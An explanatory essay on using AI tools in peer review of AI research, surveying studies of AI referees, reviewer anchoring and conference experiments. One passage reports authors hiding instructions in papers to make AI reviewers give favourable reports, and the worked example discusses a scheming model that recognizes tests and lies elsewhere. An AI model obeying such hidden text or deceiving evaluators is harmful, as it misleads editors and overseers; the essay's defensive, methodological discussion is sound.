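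Carlsmith considers AI systems about as good as the best human researchers. These systems' work should be easier to check than that of superhuman ones, and he is cautiously optimistic that building them will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The objection doesn't refute his view, but it makes an AI reviewer's good record on experimental papers weak evidence that the reviewer can judge a safety argument.

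### Conclusions that do not follow from the results

A reviewer can often tell whether a conclusion follows from the reported results just by reading the paper carefully. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI referees can do the same. They had a language model trace the reasoning in 133 AI papers, from the results to the conclusions and from there to the main finding. The model then made separate copies of each paper with a different link broken:

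- Finding: it presented a correlation as a cause, reversed the direction of a cause, or removed a condition that limited the claim.
- Conclusion: it added a result that the experiments did not support. A paper that had reported a 5% improvement now claimed 7% as well.
- Result: it weakened or negated a result but left the conclusion alone. In one paper, it lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

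Dycke and Gurevych also made copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Twelve automatic reviewers assessed the originals, 391 copies with faulty reasoning and 540 harmless copies. For each review, the researchers measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score. On all three measures, faulty reasoning had no significantly greater effect than harmless changes on any of the reviewers.

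To check that these measures could register a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych created an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. All three measures detected the difference. However, the measures track average changes, so a system that mentioned the flaw but left out another comment about soundness could appear not to have reacted. Some edits were also debatable. People who checked a sample thought about 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, but often disagreed about which ones.

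The systems used models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, so the result is a poor guide to current systems. In the more recent study by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system found most planted flaws of a similar kind.

Dycke and Gurevych also compared reviews of the same paper before and after a harmless change. The reviews shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, depending on the system.

A single report that mentions no problem is weak evidence that none exists, so it is better to ask about the reasoning directly. For the imagined paper, the reviewer could have an AI system list every condition on the results, such as the 400 prompts and the single model, and quote the sentence in the abstract that keeps or drops each one. If the authors write in the results section that deception fell "on these prompts" but write in the abstract only that it fell, they have removed a condition, as in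 the first kind of edit.

### Informal checks and machine-checked proofs

Before the deadline for ICML 2026, Google offered authors feedback from its Paper Assistant Tool, which uses Gemini models. The tool divides a paper into sections, comments on each and adds a summary. It gave feedback on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, taking about 30 minutes for each. Only the authors could see the comments.

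*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 responses to a survey of these authors. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had identified significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. Of all respondents, 92.1% said they would use it again.

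Authors know their own proofs well, so many of the gaps they fixed were probably real. But some authors may have expanded a correct step just to satisfy a future referee. The responses cover at most 19% of the papers, and people who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. The survey also did not count false objections or mistakes the tool missed, so the 35.4% measures neither precision nor recall. False objections are a particular concern because the studies by Bianchi's and Zubeldia's teams conflict on how reliable AI referees are about mathematics.

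The tool's feedback is an informal check. Like a human reader, the model judges whether each step looks right, and it can accept a wrong step or reject a correct one. For a machine-checked proof, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the program has a bug, an accepted proof establishes the theorem exactly as written.

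A theorem may be proved correctly and still not mean what the paper claims. Suppose a paper defines an honest model as one that never asserts anything it believes to be false, and proves that a training method produces an honest model if the AI judge labels every answer correctly. A machine could verify this proof, but a model that refuses every question meets this definition, and real judges make mistakes. The reviewer still has to compare the formal definitions with the claims in the text, and the assumptions with what is known about real models.

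### What experts noticed in papers written by AI agents

A paper's code can work even if the team made poor choices about what to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

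One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents debugged servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

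David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on personality. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. Africa called this potentially circular, because a model could score well just by learning the vocabulary. Rerunning the code would give the same score. He also objected that the agent had apparently picked its five main traits by hand, and that its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. Like the imagined paper, this one lacked a comparison model with ordinary training.

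In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The experiments could all be correct without supporting such a broad conclusion. He also recognized from his work in the field that the detector the agent recommended was a version of existing methods.

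The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, including the one about circular measurement. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. But the AI reviews listed the decisive flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A human reviewer who receives such a list should look for the objections that a caveat can't fix.

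Both papers were poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers could have recognized a good one. One of the outside review tools had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents' logs also contained useful evidence. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. A reader of the finished papers might not guess how quickly the agents abandoned the alternatives. When an AI system has done the research, a reviewer should ask for its logs and check which ideas it dropped and on what evidence.

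Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI agents had written them, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Another run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failures. The specific objections are more persuasive than the scores because other experts can check them against the reviews.

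### GiveWell's trial of AI critique

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has tried using AI to find weaknesses in its own research. It estimates how much good health programmes do for each dollar spent, which requires judgement as well as data. The procedure had two stages:

1. An AI system searched for recent academic studies of the programme and summarized them.
2. A second AI system read the summary and GiveWell's own analysis. Its instructions were to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the analysis already dealt with each one, and select the best 15.

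The second-stage prompt also included questions meant to draw out less obvious ideas, such as how someone from the community would argue that the programme would not work.

GiveWell used AI to critique its work in six areas. About 85% of the criticisms were either based on misunderstandings of the work or unlikely to affect its conclusions. GiveWell's staff later guessed that newer models had raised the share of relevant criticisms to around 30%, but the staff had not systematically repeated the test.

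Researchers spent about 75 minutes reviewing the AI output for each programme. If each list had 15 criticisms and 15% were useful, they found about two useful criticisms per programme, each taking more than half an hour of review time. One useful criticism was that some children recover from severe malnutrition without treatment, which could make a treatment look more effective than it is.

The AI repeated points that the analysis had already covered, even though the prompt told it to check. It also produced precise estimates without a sound basis, for example that a problem might reduce cost-effectiveness by 15% to 25%. GiveWell thinks this was probably because the AI could not work properly with the linked spreadsheets. Asking the AI to filter its own criticisms did not help.

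The AI was most useful on subjects that GiveWell had studied less. It found several unfamiliar studies about syphilis but added little on insecticide-treated bed nets, which GiveWell had already reviewed thoroughly. An alignment reviewer might likewise get more from asking an AI for overlooked research than for another opinion on a familiar argument.

The 15% is not the share of the AI's criticisms that were correct, because a criticism can be true without being important enough to change a conclusion. GiveWell's researchers were also judging criticisms of their own organization's work, and the trial did not measure how many weaknesses the AI missed.

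### A procedure for conceptual papers

A reviewer can make a conceptual paper easier to check by separating its premises. The whole procedure is untested, but the studies above support parts of it:

1. Restate the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. Put a quotation from the paper beside each premise, and add any unstated premise that the conclusion needs. An AI system can write a first draft, but the reviewer should make sure that it has not strengthened or weakened the claims.
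2. Mark the premises that an experiment or proof could check, and check those separately.
3. For each premise, ask an AI system for the strongest counterexample, meaning a specific case in which the premise is false. Ask it to quote any reply already in the paper, and allow it to answer that it has found no good counterexample.
4. Have an expert score each counterexample. If two experts are available, they should score separately before discussing their differences.

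Suppose the authors of the imagined paper write a follow-up arguing that their trained model is not scheming. The reviewer restates the argument like this:

1. A scheming model is willing to deceive its developers.
2. Any model willing to deceive its developers would lie in response to many of the 400 prompts.
3. The trained model lies in response to only 20 of them.
4. Therefore, the trained model is not scheming.

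The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. A rerun can check only premise 3.

The expert can borrow a scoring method from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of arguments on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory, and rated them by hand. They believe that people can agree more easily on whether a critique is good than on which side of a philosophical dispute is right. Their scores include centrality (how much the argument depends on the point under attack) and strength (how far the attack succeeds), both from 0 to 1.

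Cooper and colleagues recommend multiplying a critique's centrality and strength scores instead of using either alone, because raters divide their judgement between the two differently. One rater gave a critique of an argument about voting 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

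An expert might score the counterexamples to the argument about scheming as follows:

| Premise | Counterexample from the AI | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model could hide its aims by staying silent, without deceiving anyone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | A model could recognize the test, answer honestly and lie elsewhere | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | The 20 remaining lies prove that the model is scheming | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

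A clearer definition of deception would probably answer the first counterexample. The second is a serious problem for the argument. The third fails because a model may lie for other reasons, such as to please a user.

An AI system could do the scoring faster, but it might accept a bad objection. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports Dahlia's belief, so someone could accept it without accepting any moral claim. The moral claim comes from the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

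This was one of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes. GPT-5, the best model that Cooper and colleagues tested, had less than half the error of random scoring when ranking critiques of the same argument. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. One person supplied most of the human ratings, so the test largely measures agreement with her.

Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At that rate, an expert would need 50 minutes to two and a half hours to score ten counterexamples. A long argument would take longer, and it might contain a wrong step that nobody can find, as in the obfuscated arguments that complicate debate.

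In the example, the authors could respond to the second counterexample by claiming only that the model rarely lies on these prompts. They could also hide similar questions in ordinary work, where the model is less likely to recognize a test, and see whether it lies more often. If it does, that is strong evidence against premise 2. If it doesn't, the reviewer still has to judge whether the model might have recognized the hidden questions as tests too.

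## Combining the tools with the reviewer's own judgement

A reviewer who plans to use an AI system must decide when to read its output. Reading the AI report first is quickest, because the reviewer can go straight to the passages it criticizes. Writing notes first takes longer, but it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing another opinion. The reviewer can also finish the review and then have an AI system comment on it.

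The main risk of reading the report first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer may also rely too much on the tool, accepting its objections unchecked or assuming that a passage it didn't criticize is sound. The programmers studied by Tufano and colleagues may have made the second mistake.

### Committing to an answer first

Reviewers who write notes first can still rely too much on the AI. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's answer, and many still followed it when it was wrong.

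In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Participants chose an answer and said how confident they were, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could change their minds. They knew that the model was usually right. Its answers, collected beforehand, were correct for three of the four questions.

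Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started undecided would have ended up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This had no significant overall benefit, but these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result still supports asking an AI system for the best defence of a paper as well as its flaws.

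The other experiment gave people more time and internet access. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, again with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They recorded a first guess, read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

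In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for the most correct answers did not prevent this. The researchers suggest that people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. A reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that an AI's quotation is accurate and then accepting the objection built on it.

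Ten other people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. This could easily be luck in a group of ten, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable reviewer will gain from AI help.

The experiments did not require participants to be experts, and the AI models they used are now old. Everyone also answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiments did not test whether seeing it first would have been worse. Notes on a paper also have an advantage over a choice between two answers, because a reviewer who has written down five flaws keeps all five unless they decide to delete one after reading the AI report.

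### When adding a person makes the result worse

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to *Confirmation bias*, the combination of person and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference.

Results also varied by task. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but did better when creating content. Working together usually beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but adding a person to a better AI usually made the result worse, perhaps because people overruled correct answers.

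Reviewing a paper involves both kinds of task. Listing possible flaws is closer to creating content, while choosing a verdict is a decision. A reviewer might therefore gain more from an AI's list of flaws than from its recommendation to accept or reject.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants with a model may have done well just by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest, which works only while people can answer questions the model gets wrong.

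It is becoming less clear whether humans or AI systems are better at reviewing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, claim that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two recent comparisons that disagree with each other. In one, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, which covered 40 cardiology manuscripts, editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

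An AI referee can be better than a human reviewer overall but worse at finding some kinds of flaw, such as the omissions that every system in Litvak's study missed. A reviewer should therefore reject an AI's objection only for a specific reason, and should spend more time on the kinds of flaw the AI tends to miss.

### AI comments on finished reviews

The organizers of ICLR 2025 tested AI comments on finished reviews in a randomized study. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that the conference received 44,831 reviews and selected about half for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the review and the paper. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Only the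 reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, so the feedback prompted a revision in roughly 17 of every 100 reviews.

Reviewers who revised their reviews after receiving feedback added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. However, these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

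None of these results shows that reviewers found more errors. The designers built the system not to suggest new points. In one example, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to two other tasks and what difficulties would arise. The reviewer pasted both questions into the review word for word. The authors could respond more easily, but the reviewer had not identified another flaw. People may also prefer a longer review for its length alone, as Goldberg and colleagues found with padded reviews.

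AI feedback could make a review more accurate by correcting a misunderstanding. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the paper to prove it. The study did not measure how many false criticisms reviewers removed, and the feedback did not significantly change acceptance rates.

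*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had used the tool and interviewed nine of them. Forty of the 51 said they had intended to revise their review, and 29 did, more than twice the rate for the whole conference, probably because more engaged reviewers volunteered for the survey. Most of those who described their changes had added explanations or clarified their wording, and one wrote, "Some language changes, but not my decisions."

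Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. Several interviewees found the comments too general, and one said he never went back to a finished review. Some wanted help with harder work, such as tracing a paper's ideas back to earlier research.

Comments on a finished review cannot anchor the reviewer's first judgement, but these comments came when reviewers were reluctant to do more work, and most were about wording. An AI system that listed possible missed flaws at that stage might be more useful, if the reviewer had set aside time to investigate them.

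### AI help during the review

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment at ICML 2026, which randomly assigned some of its papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

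The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Their length accounted for part of that difference.

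The trial compared policies on AI use, and many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way the policy forbade. The effect of using AI could therefore be larger than the difference between the groups.

Sharma and colleagues found higher scores in AI-assisted reviews than in unassisted ones, but allowing limited AI use did not raise scores at ICML. The higher scores may come from heavier use than ICML allowed, or from differences between reviewers who choose to use AI and those who don't.

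NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to look more directly at AI help with reviewing. For each paper, a participating reviewer is randomly assigned one of three conditions:

- no AI assistance
- a conversation with a language model, with minimal guidance
- a conversation with more structured guidance

The model is built into the conference's reviewing website, which records every exchange. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each one came from. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by early October 2026.

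Comparing the two assisted conditions could show whether guidance helps reviewers use a model well. But area chairs will judge the reviews without an answer key, so they may reward clear writing and overlook flaws that the reviewers missed. Participation is also voluntary for reviewers and authors. The published design does not specify whether reviewers must form an opinion before consulting the model, so the experiment may not settle which order is better.

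### How many flaws escape

An invented example shows why the order could matter. Suppose an AI referee misses 30% of a paper's real flaws and a reviewer working alone misses 40%. If the reviewer writes notes first and accepts every true finding from the AI, a flaw escapes only when both miss it:

flaws that escape = AI's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on those flaws

If the two miss flaws independently, this is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%.

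Now suppose the reviewer reads the AI report first and looks less carefully at the passages it doesn't mention. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the flaws the AI missed, the share missed by both is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. Together they still catch more than either would alone, so the reviewer may not notice that the number of missed flaws has doubled.

A reviewer may also wrongly reject some of the AI's true findings. A reviewer who writes notes before reading the AI report has already found 60% of the flaws on its list and needs persuading only about the rest. If they wrongly reject 10% of those, they miss another 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 2.8%, of all flaws, which brings the total missed to 14.8%. A reviewer who starts with the AI report might reject 10% of all its true findings. That adds 7 percentage points and brings the total missed to 31%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

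Independence is an optimistic assumption, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose 20 of 100 flaws are omissions and the other 80 are visible in the text:

| | Omissions (20) | Visible flaws (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the AI | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Missed by both, with notes first | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 |

The overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%, and the misses are independent within each group, but the reviewer and the AI referee now both miss 18% of the flaws instead of 12%. Most of those are omissions. If the reviewer used some extra time to look for omissions and missed 50% of them instead of 80%, the total would fall to 12.6%. A second AI referee would help less if it missed the same omissions as the first, and AI reviewers overlap with each other more than human reviewers do.

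### A plan for a four-hour review

No study has tested the following plan as a whole. It takes as long as an unassisted review, and the reviewer spends the time saved by the tools looking for what the tools miss. The times given are invented and assume an experimental paper with code.

| Task | Minutes without tools | Minutes with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and write notes | 90 | 90 |
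| Run the code and search for flaws by hand | 120 | 0 |
| Start the tools and sort their findings | 0 | 20 |
| Verify the serious findings | 0 | 60 |
| Look for flaws the tools tend to miss | 0 | 40 |
| Write the review | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 240 | 240 |

A reviewer first needs permission to use the tools. *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (The Scientist, 2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026 forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots outside its experiment. The organizers hid instructions in the papers to make chatbots use telltale phrases. Some authors have also hidden instructions asking for a favourable report, so a reviewer should look for hidden text before giving a paper to an AI system. One NeurIPS reviewer found hidden text by converting the PDFs into Word documents.

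1. **Start the tools and leave their output closed.** An agent can rerun the code and an AI referee can read the paper while the reviewer works.
2. **Write notes.** The reviewer lists the flaws they find and what the authors ought to have disclosed, then gives a provisional verdict and a level of confidence. Saving a dated copy makes it possible to see later what the AI changed.
3. **Sort the findings.** The reviewer merges duplicates and puts the findings that could change the verdict at the top, whether they came from the AI or from the notes.
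4. **Verify each serious finding.** Sixty minutes allows ten minutes each for six findings. The reviewer should look for evidence against each one as well as for it, because confirming one detail can make a wrong objection seem sound.
5. **Look for what the tools miss.** The reviewer returns to the list of expected disclosures, reads some of the raw data and asks whether the test measures what the paper claims.
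6. **Write the review.** The reviewer compares the final verdict with the provisional one and notes which evidence changed it. If the only reason is that the AI sounded confident, the change needs another look.

For the imagined paper about deceptive answers, the reviewer would need the whole hour set aside for verification to check the objection about refusals against all 60 changed answers. Checking a random sample of 20 would leave time for other findings.

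The reviewer could spend the next 40 minutes reading a random 40 of the 380 answers that the judge labelled honest after training. Suppose the judge missed half of the lies, so that 20 of these 380 answers are deceptive. The sample would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one, although the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

The plan fails if checking takes longer than expected. Chen, Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT made reviews easier to write but did not shorten the work, because reviewers had to verify its output. If the tools return 20 serious findings, the reviewer can spend more time checking them or put some of them to the authors as questions. Reporting them all as established flaws would leave the checking to the authors.

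Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, describe what can happen when AI produces output faster than people can assess it. Twelve AI researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result outright and modified five, but the log does not show what they decided about the other 27.

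The observers may have been too busy to record every decision, so the missing records do not prove that nobody checked those results. But all three teams said they struggled to absorb the output, and two admitted that they had continued without vetting it. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment. There was no comparison group without AI, so the deadline alone could have caused these problems.

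A reviewer can keep a simpler log by marking each serious finding as confirmed, rejected, sent to the authors as a question, or unchecked. If many remain unchecked, the reviewer should stop generating new findings, because running another AI referee would only add to the backlog.

Some evidence supports concentrating human attention on a few important decisions. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies from start to finish. When the agents worked without human decisions, 72 of 100 runs had a critical failure. The figure fell to 16 of 100 when fixed programs handled the data and statistics and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause, and publication.

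A smaller experiment suggested that the fixed programs and the human decisions each helped. But the method for establishing cause was not credible in 35% of the runs with human approval. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the approvals took or how people decided on them, and the agents were producing research, not reviewing it. The result still supports having reviewers verify findings that could stop a paper before those that would only improve it.

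### Testing reviewers as well as tools

A reviewer cannot tell from ordinary work whether reading AI reports has made them less observant. An organization that reviews many papers can find out by planting errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, so missing such errors would not be unusual.

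The most useful planted errors are those the AI report does not mention. A colleague can add an error to a copy of a paper, run the AI referee and, if it finds the error, delete that comment before the reviewer sees the report. The test then measures how often the reviewer catches flaws that the report misses. In the invented example, the reviewer caught 60% of them when writing notes first and 20% when reading the report first. Adding a false objection to the report would test for the opposite mistake, accepting whatever the AI says. Reviewers should agree to such tests in advance and learn the answers afterwards, and nobody should send the altered review to the authors.

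A large effect would show up quickly. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 withheld errors with notes first and 4 of 20 with the report first, the difference would be about 2.8 standard errors, assuming the errors are independent. The organization should assign the order at random so that the harder papers don't all end up in the same group.

Reviewers could also lose skill over months or years. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that AI assistance can reduce people's opportunities to develop expertise, and other work suggesting that it can support learning. They say neither effect is well understood in peer review.

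As a precaution, a reviewer could do one review in ten without AI, including some papers with planted errors, and compare the results from year to year. To tell whether a fall in recall from 60% to 50% was due to chance, an organization would need about 200 planted errors in each period, so it would have to pool results from many reviewers. Unassisted reviews also give reviewers practice at reading a whole paper and deciding for themselves what to check.
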